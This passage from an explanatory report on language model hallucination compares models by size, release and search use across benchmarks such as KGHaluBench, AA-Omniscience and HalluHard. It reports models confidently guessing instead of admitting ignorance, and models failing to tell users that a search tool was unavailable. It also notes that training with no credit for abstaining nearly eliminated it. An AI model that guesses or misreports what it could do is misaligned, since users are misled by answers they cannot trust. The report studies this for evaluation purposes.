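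Size helped most on topics with a large literature. Smith and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance, and fitted this curve to 16 models from four families:

quality = σ(1.48 log<sub>10</sub> *P* + 0.46 log<sub>10</sub> *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the curve predicts a score of 0.26 for an 8B model and 0.81 for a 405B one. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, it predicts 0.04 and 0.35. The curve is a rough guide, explaining about 60% of the variation between models and topics. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change. This fits the argument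 that models hallucinate most about facts that are rare in their training text.

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistaking the subject from getting details wrong in *KGHaluBench*. They picked subjects at random from the public database Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. An automated check first compared the overview with a description of the subject. If they differed too much, the answer counted as a hallucination about the subject as a whole. Otherwise, a second check looked for the three facts.

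Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters mistook the subject in 54.75% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.91% for large commercial models. The gap was much smaller for errors of detail, at about 51.5% compared with 27%. These averages compare open models with commercial ones from other developers, so the models differ in more than size. Two pairs of models, each from a single family, allow a better comparison.

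| Model | Abstained | Mistook the subject | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 11% | 27% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 39% | 23% | 42% |

In both pairs, the larger model did better on both measures, with the bigger gain in identifying the subject. The larger Llama also abstained more often than the smaller one, so larger models do not always guess more often. The larger gpt-oss abstained less often than the smaller one, but it still misidentified the subject in a smaller share of all questions (14%, compared with 22%).

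The error rate for details includes omissions as well as hallucinations, because a fact that the model left out counts as wrong. The second check also covers only answers that passed the first, and a larger model passes the first check on more obscure subjects, whose details are harder to recall. Its advantage on details would probably be greater if the models were compared on the same subjects.

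### Things that do not exist

Recalling more facts helps a model less when the right response is to say that a request can't be met. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no code can satisfy and gave them to 17 models with downloadable weights. Some requests contradict a known result, such as asking for an exact count of the different items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a plausible package or feature that doesn't exist. A model counted as hallucinating if it wrote code that relied on the impossible result or the invented package or feature, even if it also warned the user.

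| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A model can learn the famous limits of computing from the many textbooks that explain them, but no textbook lists the packages that don't exist. To recognize that a package doesn't exist, a model needs to remember nearly all the names that do, and Guo and Li's result suggests that this takes a lot of memory. The models did well when a name looked wrong, falling for a misspelled package name in only 14% of cases, but they fell for a correctly spelled, invented JavaScript package in 94%. Invented packages are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to make up.

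The table probably overstates the effect of size alone. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32B with their parameters rounded to 4 bits, which saves memory but can make a model worse, and ran the larger ones at full precision. The link between size and hallucination was not statistically significant for plausible but nonexistent things.

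Comparisons within model families give mixed results. The gpt-oss models with 20B and 120B parameters both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26%, against 30%) and no better on nonexistent things (80%, against 79%). But in the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the rate fell from 69% at 7B to 37% at 32B, with both models' weights rounded to 4 bits. One possible reason for the difference is that the gpt-oss models use only some of their parameters for each word. The larger one has nearly six times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many for each word.

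In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ran a similar test outside programming. They recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models what each one meant, when it originated, where it was from or whether it existed. Any response other than an abstention counted as a hallucination.

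Averaged over these kinds of question, the rate for the Qwen3 family fell from 21% at 1.7B to 13% at 4B, 9% at 8B and 7% at 14B, but rose to 18% at 32B. A 70B Llama model also did worse than an 8B one, although the two came from different releases. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which tested models on answering from supplied documents, found a similarly uneven pattern for Llama 3.1. The models invented answers to 40% of trick questions at 8B, 50% at 70B and 27% at 405B.

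The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Jung and Gonen asked the 32B Qwen3 model directly whether an invented event, place or work existed, it failed to abstain only 8% of the time. When they asked where the invented thing was from or where it took place, the rate was 43%. The model could evidently reject many of these names but didn't do so when the question assumed they were real, and memorizing more facts won't fix that. Some small models also had low rates partly because they often abstain, even on questions about real things.

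### Errors that build up in long answers

Chakrabarti studied how errors build up in long answers and concluded, in the words of his subtitle, that "Hallucinations Snowball Faster in Bigger Language Models". He had models from three families write long factual answers. A Claude model then split the answers into individual claims and marked each as supported or unsupported, using web search in most of the tests.

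From these marks he estimated two quantities for each model. The initial gap is the share of claims that are unsupported at the start of an answer. Degradation is how much that share has risen by the end, relative to where it started:

degradation = (share at end − share at start) / share at start

The table shows results for the Qwen3 family on LongFact++, a set of open-ended questions on many topics. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

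| Model | Claims supported overall | Initial gap | Degradation | Unsupported at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

Overall, the share of supported claims is twice as high for the largest model (32B) as for the smallest (1.7B), and the larger model does better at every point in the answer. It makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of an answer than the smallest model does at the start, even though its degradation over the course of an answer is eleven times as large.

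The two findings are compatible because degradation is measured relative to the starting rate, so the same rise gives a larger degradation when that rate is low. A rise from 10% to 20% is a degradation of 100%, while a rise from 60% to 70% is a degradation of only 17%. In percentage points, the rate rises within an answer by 9 for the 0.6B model, 23 for the 4B model and 17 for the 32B model, so the rise doesn't keep growing with size. A high starting rate also limits how large degradation can be. Chakrabarti's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from a set of biographies on which the 1.7B model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported. Since that share can't go above 100%, the model's degradation could not have exceeded 11%.

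Chakrabarti anticipates part of this objection by also estimating how quickly the odds of an unsupported claim rise through an answer, which doesn't involve dividing by the starting rate. He found a statistically significant rise in 20 of 22 cases. This is good evidence that answers deteriorate as they go on, but not that larger models deteriorate faster. On LongFact++, the slope of this rise increases from 0.40 at 0.6B to 1.00 at 4B, but shows no clear trend across the three larger models (0.98, 0.81 and 1.14).

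His case is stronger for obscure subjects. He also tested the models on 48 subjects that people had asked chatbots about, half of which had no Wikipedia page. The initial gap fell from 89% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 45% for the largest. By the end of an answer, the estimated shares were 92% and 85%, so most of the larger model's advantage had gone. The 32B model also did worse than the 14B model at the end of an answer, as it did on the biographies. The estimates are rough because there were so few subjects, but they suggest that a good opening paragraph is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is good.

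The claim about snowballing also involves a ratio. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 0.6B model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8B model, the ratio was 1.71. It was higher because the chance of an unsupported claim fell less after an unsupported claim (from 80% to 50%) than after a supported one (from 74% to 29%). An error in a larger model's answer is therefore a stronger sign of another, even though the larger model makes fewer errors.

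Chakrabarti also tried to interrupt the build-up. After an error, he used a larger model to make the smaller one less likely to choose words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, which suggests that many later errors depend on which words the model happens to pick. However, the method needs a better model running alongside, and some of that model's knowledge may end up in the answer.

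### Ignorance and guessing

Increasing a model's size mainly reduces errors caused by missing knowledge, such as confusing one subject with another, misremembering a well-documented fact or failing to recognize a well-known impossibility. It helps less with obscure details and barely reduces the tendency to answer questions that have no answer. Jackson and colleagues found the same split on their difficult factual questions, where accuracy rose with parameter count but the guess rate did not consistently fall.

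Training can matter as much as size for that tendency. In Dasu and colleagues' test, two models of almost the same size, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, hallucinated on 29% and 68% of the impossible requests. That gap is slightly wider than the gap between the averages for the smallest group of models (77%) and the largest (40%). The largest model in the test, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671B parameters, hallucinated on 53% and wrote code for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

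## Do newly released models hallucinate less than their predecessors?

Newer models usually give fewer wrong answers than their predecessors, although a few releases have been worse. Models' knowledge has grown greatly, which steadily reduces the overall error rate. Their rate of guessing has fallen sharply with some releases and risen with others.

Comparisons between releases are harder to interpret than comparisons between sizes within a family, because a developer may change a model's size, training data and post-training at once. Testers may also run the two models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a question before answering. These comparisons can therefore show whether users get fewer falsehoods, but they rarely show why.

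### A step backwards in 2025

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 as successors to o1 and its smaller versions. All were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's system card, both new models hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people.

| PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Neither | Guess rate |
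|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

The first two columns are OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates. The other two are calculated from them, assuming both rates are shares of all questions. If that is right, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but rarely abstained, and most of its additional answers were wrong. The smaller o4-mini answered fewer questions correctly than o1, even though it attempted more.

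OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct claims and more false ones. It added that smaller models know less about the world, and that the cause needed more research. Neil Chowdhury of the research group Transluce suggested to the news site TechCrunch that the reinforcement learning used for these models amplified problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces. That would fit later experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which training with a reward that gave no credit for abstaining nearly eliminated abstention. Neither OpenAI nor Chowdhury presented an experiment on o3 to support their explanation.

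The next release, GPT-5 in August 2025, reversed the trend. OpenAI compared models on prompts from real ChatGPT use, with web browsing turned on, and published the results in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
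| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

A claim by the reasoning version of GPT-5 was about a third as likely to be false as one by o3. The model made nearly as many correct claims as o3, so it did not improve simply by saying less. The fast version did give shorter answers, with about one fewer correct claim each than GPT-4o's. The chart also shows that, despite the regression, o3 with browsing was about as error-prone as the older GPT-4o on the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT.

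### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI repeated this kind of test for its next two releases. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the prompts are representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model with web access looks for factual errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one major error.

The first two rows of the table are Aigazine's readings of OpenAI's charts. The last row comes from a blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which takes its figures from the news site Mashable. These figures appear to be shares of answers when the models could not browse the web.

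| Reasoning versions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Average rate without browsing | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

With browsing, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 did better than either. Without browsing, each release improved on the one before. GPT-5.1's worse results with browsing may therefore be due to how it used search results, or they may be due to chance. If each model had answered 2,000 separate prompts, two equally good models could easily differ by 1.5 percentage points through random variation alone.

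The choice of predecessor also affects how large the improvement looks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it said that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, with search on and reasoning effort at its maximum. Aigazine's figures give a similar reduction of 34%. Compared with GPT-5, the reduction is only 21%. In the system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 more modestly, as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

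The figures in this series are not directly comparable with those in the earlier chart. GPT-5's reasoning version appears in both, and its rate of false claims is 4.5% in the earlier chart and 1.1% in this series. But its share of answers with a major error is higher in this series, at 7.3% rather than 4.8%. A stricter or more lenient grader would normally move both figures in the same direction, so OpenAI probably also changed the prompts or the way it counted claims. OpenAI also warns that its comparisons use the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the version at launch.

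A single model's hallucination rate also varies with the type of prompt. With browsing on, between 0.7% and 1.0% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version were false on LongFact and FActScore, two public tests that ask for long factual answers, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. That is less than a quarter of its rate on the ChatGPT prompts in the same system card.

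### GPT-6 Astra and the flagged conversations

By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting a different test, based on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI measured how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the error that the user had flagged.

The rate of repeated flagged errors is the narrower of the two measures, since a model can avoid an old mistake and make a new one in the same answer. The selection bias described earlier also affects this rate more, because older models made all the flagged errors. Neither rate applies to everyday use, because the test used only conversations that already contained an error.

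OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The gains were largest when the models had very little time to reason, so people who use the fastest settings may notice the improvement more than people who use slower ones.

The size of the gain is less certain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. The first copies listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures were back. Depending on the version, Astra hallucinated about a third or a fifth as often as Sol.

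OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. Noise of that size could not easily explain the whole eight-point gap between the models, but because the lower rate is only 4.2%, it makes any precise ratio between them unreliable. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, also complained that the system card did not give the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how much of the difference could be chance.

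OpenAI had also used flagged conversations earlier, when it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. It reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in those conversations than GPT-5.3 Instant, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records both figures and cautions that such results are sensitive to the choice of prompts. Both figures are relative reductions, so they don't show how many errors remained.

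Together, OpenAI's results are good evidence that its models got better at answering the questions its users ask. It is hard to tell from them how much better, because OpenAI chose the prompts, changed the tests between releases and used other models to grade the answers.

### Tests that outsiders can repeat

Independent testers prefer fixed sets of short questions, which they can put to every company's models in the same way. OpenAI published the best known set, SimpleQA, in 2024. Most of its 4,326 questions were ones that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. Researchers at Google later released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions with wrong answers corrected and near-duplicates removed. By late 2025 the strongest models were doing much better on the original set. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of it correctly in the test by Kalai and colleagues.

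AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test described earlier, is harder. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had a language model write the questions from academic and industry sources. The models being tested have to answer from memory.

The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so a model that is right on 50% of questions, wrong on 30% and abstains on the rest scores 20. This is the penalty scheme from the section on training, with one point lost for each wrong answer.

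Anyone who knows two of the published figures can work out the others:

overall error rate = accuracy − index = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

For example, GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but was almost as likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of about 89%, so its overall error rate was about 45% (0.50 × 0.89). For GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis published an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, so the overall error rate was 37% (57 − 20). Dividing that by the 43% of questions it didn't get right gives a guess rate of 86%.

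In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it without having got worse. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, which makes it possible to check whether models have memorized the public ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports an average gap of only 0.2 points between the two sets across 86 models, so there is little sign of memorization.

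Developers have a reason to care about the result because it counts towards the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. The current index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding guesses 5%. A prominent ranking therefore now rewards abstention, as Kalai and colleagues had urged. However, a model that abstained on every question would still get a third of the credit available for this test.

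### A year of AA-Omniscience

When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, followed by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models did well because they rarely guessed, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because they answered more questions correctly.

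The table lists some of the leading models since then. Accuracy and index are from Artificial Analysis's leaderboards, and the last three columns are calculated from them. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the guess rates could be off by several points.

| Model | Leaderboard | Accuracy | Index | Overall error rate | Guess rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
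| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 16 | 40% | 91% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 61% | 37 | 24% | 62% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026, version 1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% | 87% |

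The two Gemini models in Artificial Analysis's March leaderboard are the clearest case of a company reducing guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave just over half as many wrong answers because it abstained far more often. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the guess rate fell by 38 percentage points. The calculated fall is 42 points, and rounding can explain the difference.

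Anthropic's series looks different. In Artificial Analysis's August figures and Jackson and colleagues' September leaderboard, Fable 5.1 gave slightly more correct answers than Fable 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, so its index score was the same. Fable 5.2 then halved the overall error rate, mainly by answering more questions correctly, on a version of the test that is harder for most models.

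The guess rates of OpenAI's models stayed high until the autumn. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Because Astra answered more questions correctly and guessed less often on the rest, its overall error rate must be more than two fifths lower than Sol's, whatever its exact accuracy. This result agrees with OpenAI's own report of a large improvement on flagged conversations, and it comes from questions that neither OpenAI nor its users chose.

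The smaller models in the series improved too. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the guess rate fell from 60% to 54% and accuracy rose by 8 points.

### Why the autumn figures disagree

Published guess rates for the newest models range from 4% to 59%. The spread comes partly from real differences between companies and partly from the settings.

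| Model | Reasoning effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra dates from its November release, covered in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rates for Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' late-October announcement of Carbon, and Carbon's rate at medium effort comes from the December leaderboard.

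Both figures for Carbon can be right because they describe different settings. Carbon apparently attempts more answers when it reasons more, but this isn't true of every model. For Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis reports accuracies of 77%, 78% and 79% at the three highest settings, with indexes of 64, 65 and 67, which imply a guess rate of just under 60% at each setting. If a buyer compares one model at medium effort with another at maximum effort, the difference may reflect the settings as much as the models.

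GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate of 59% is hard to compare with GPT-6 Astra's 51%, because the older figure comes from version 1 of the test and the newer one from version 1.1. Removing easy questions should affect the guess rate much less than the accuracy, since questions that a model answers correctly don't count towards its guess rate. The increase may therefore be real. But some of the removed questions could have been ones on which GPT-6 Astra guessed or abstained, so the two figures can't confirm it. GPT-6.2 Astra still had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2.

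A model's overall error rate can't be higher than its guess rate, so Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of the questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Fable still has the highest index because it gives so many right answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer lost a model three points instead of one, Fable's score would drop from 67 to 43, and Argon would overtake it as long as it answered about half of the questions correctly.

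However, a nearly useless model can also have a low guess rate. In September the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. In December a 1.7-billion-parameter model had the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. Models this small answer few questions correctly, and they get these rates by abstaining on nearly all the others.

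### More knowledge or fewer guesses?

The overall error rate is the share of questions a model doesn't answer correctly multiplied by its guess rate, so it falls only if at least one of these two rates falls. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the share of questions not answered correctly fell by 40%, from 35% to 21%, while the guess rate fell by about a tenth. The split was similar from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, most or all of the improvement came from guessing less.

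Models have mostly gained knowledge from release to release, but their guess rates have not followed a similar trend. In the test's launch paper in November 2025, no model got more than 39% of the questions right. A year later, the best one got 79% on a harder version. OpenAI's guess rate rose from about 86% for GPT-5.5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol before falling to 51%, and Anthropic's rose between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. xAI, which had relied on accuracy in 2025, had the lowest guess rate on Artificial Analysis's April leaderboard, at 17% for Grok 4.20.

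This pattern suggests that how often a model guesses depends largely on what its developer rewards in post-training. The small-model experiments described earlier support this, since changing the reward was enough to triple a model's abstentions. A company can reduce guessing within months if it works on the problem, but guessing can increase again when the company focuses on something else. The claim that "models have not learned to admit ignorance" is therefore too strong in 2026, though the next release may not guess less than the last.

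Tests outside AA-Omniscience show similar reversals. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2 would answer questions about charts from scientific papers when the charts had been removed. GPT-5.1 answered 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 answered 89% of the time, even though GPT-5.2 made fewer factual errors in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict instructions, such as to reply only with a whole number, which left no room to say that the chart was missing. When it relaxed those instructions, GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1.

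GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a related test, in which OpenAI set tasks that needed a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

As models improve, the guess rate also becomes harder to interpret. When a model answers half the questions correctly, most of its errors are probably on questions it learned little about. When it answers four fifths correctly, more of its errors may come from false information that it learned and gives with confidence, and training it to abstain when unsure won't remove those. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more. If 2% of the official answers were wrong, they could account for only a small part of GPT-5.4's 45% error rate but as much as a sixth of Fable 5.2's 12%.

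## Do search and source documents keep models accurate in real work?

Search and supplied documents prevent many hallucinations. A model with web search can answer short factual questions correctly almost every time. But in a demanding 2026 test of detailed professional questions that call for cited sources, even the best system failed to support about 30% of its claims.

A model with web search usually writes a query, gets back links and short extracts from a search engine, and opens some of the pages. It then answers using the text of those pages along with the user's question, so it doesn't have to recall the facts from its training. A company's chatbot may search internal files in the same way.

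Each step can also go wrong. The model may pick an outdated or unreliable page, misread a good one, or fill a gap in it from memory. It may also cite a page that does not support its claim, which readers can easily miss because the link works and the page is on the right subject.

### A test that search alone does not solve

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, argue that search has made many older tests too easy. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about half from memory in the test by Kalai and colleagues. About 3% of the questions are probably faulty, so there is little room left to improve. Each question has one short answer, often found on a single page.

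The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of which have more than 1,000 citations and half between 5 and 30. The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Outside coding, the models must cite a source for every factual claim.

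To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three non-coding fields and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field. For each claim, a grading model searches the web, reads the cited source and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, one claim said that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive" knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it says that the answers to its questions should not change over time.

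Code rarely comes with citations, so in the coding test an answer counts as a hallucination if it installs or imports something that does not exist, calls a nonexistent function or invents an option for a real function.

The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
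|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages combine percentages of claims with a percentage of answers, because the coding test scores whole answers rather than individual claims. With that test excluded, search cut the average from 71% to 31% for Opus and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Opus did worse than GPT-5.2 without search but better with it, so a test of what models remember is a poor guide to which one will do best with search.

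The rate was higher with search in two cases, Opus on coding and GPT-5.2 on law, but neither increase is good evidence that search did harm. With 600 coding answers for each version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Opus's about one time in five, even if every answer were independent. GPT-5.2's increase on law was smaller, at two percentage points. Search seems to have brought these models no clear benefit on those tasks.

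### Real sources, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the overall hallucination rate gives the rate of claims that cite a real source but misreport it.

| Research questions | Wrong or invented reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 47% | 25% |
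| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. That accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement, since the share of its claims that misreported a real source barely changed. But GPT-5.2 cited many more real sources with search, so its use of them did get somewhat better. Among claims with a real reference, the share that were unsupported fell from 66% without search to 49% with it for GPT-5.2, and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

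Part of Opus's lead may come from its choice of sources. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedias and similar works far more often than GPT did, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have described papers after seeing only a title and an extract. If so, better software for opening files would remove some of these errors without changing the model. An encyclopedia entry is easier to report correctly, but a scientist might still prefer a citation to the original paper.

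### What the 30% measures

Opus's rate of 30% can include true statements and miss false ones, so it is not the share of its statements that are false. In law, the grader is instructed to fail a citation if any detail in it is wrong, such as the year or the page number, and to fail a claim if the source supports only part of it. A true statement of the law with a wrong page number therefore counts as a hallucination. But if a model accurately repeats a false statement from an unreliable website and cites that website, the claim passes, because the grader checks it only against the source.

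The test also requires citations, which makes it harder for a model without search because it has to recall references from memory. The rates of 60% and more without search are therefore a poor guide to everyday answers, since someone who asks a chatbot to explain a rule of evidence may not want a reference. They do apply to a student or lawyer who asks a chatbot without search for a referenced answer.

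Fan and colleagues checked the grader against two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours assessing more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the judgments about whether a source supported a claim. The grader matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the judgments about support. An older automated method, which uses only search extracts, matched the consensus on 81.8% of those judgments. Errors in about one judgment in eight can't explain a fall from 84% to 30%, but they could easily change the order of models that are a few points apart. The grader receives only about 1,500 words from the passages that seem most relevant, so it may miss support elsewhere in a long document.

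All the models tested date from the second half of 2025. Leading models have since become more knowledgeable, and some guess much less, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for the best systems of December 2026.

### Larger models, longer conversations and more reasoning

Within each company's range, the more capable models hallucinated less. Without search or extended reasoning, the average rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. In the Claude 4.5 range, it was 80% for Haiku, 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. Between the smallest and largest GPT-5 models, the rate fell from 77% to 53% on law but only from 97% to 91% on research questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that the names of papers appear widely online, while the details often appear only in the papers themselves. That would explain why a larger model's better memory helps little on research questions.

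Adding search reduced the average more than using a larger or newer model did. Moving from Haiku to Opus reduced it by about 20 percentage points, and adding search to Opus reduced it by another 30. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2, both with reasoning, reduced it by 11 points, and adding search to GPT-5.2 reduced it by another 16.

Reasoning had an uneven effect. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 46% of claims with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus stayed between 45% and 46% at all three settings. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models averaged 77% and 76%. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer answers when they reason more, giving them more chances to make errors. But the rate is a share of claims, so longer answers raise it only if the extra claims are less reliable than the others, which could happen if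 a model adds obscure details after covering the main points.

Outside coding, the rate also rose as a conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, as they can within one long answer. To support this, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), while Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

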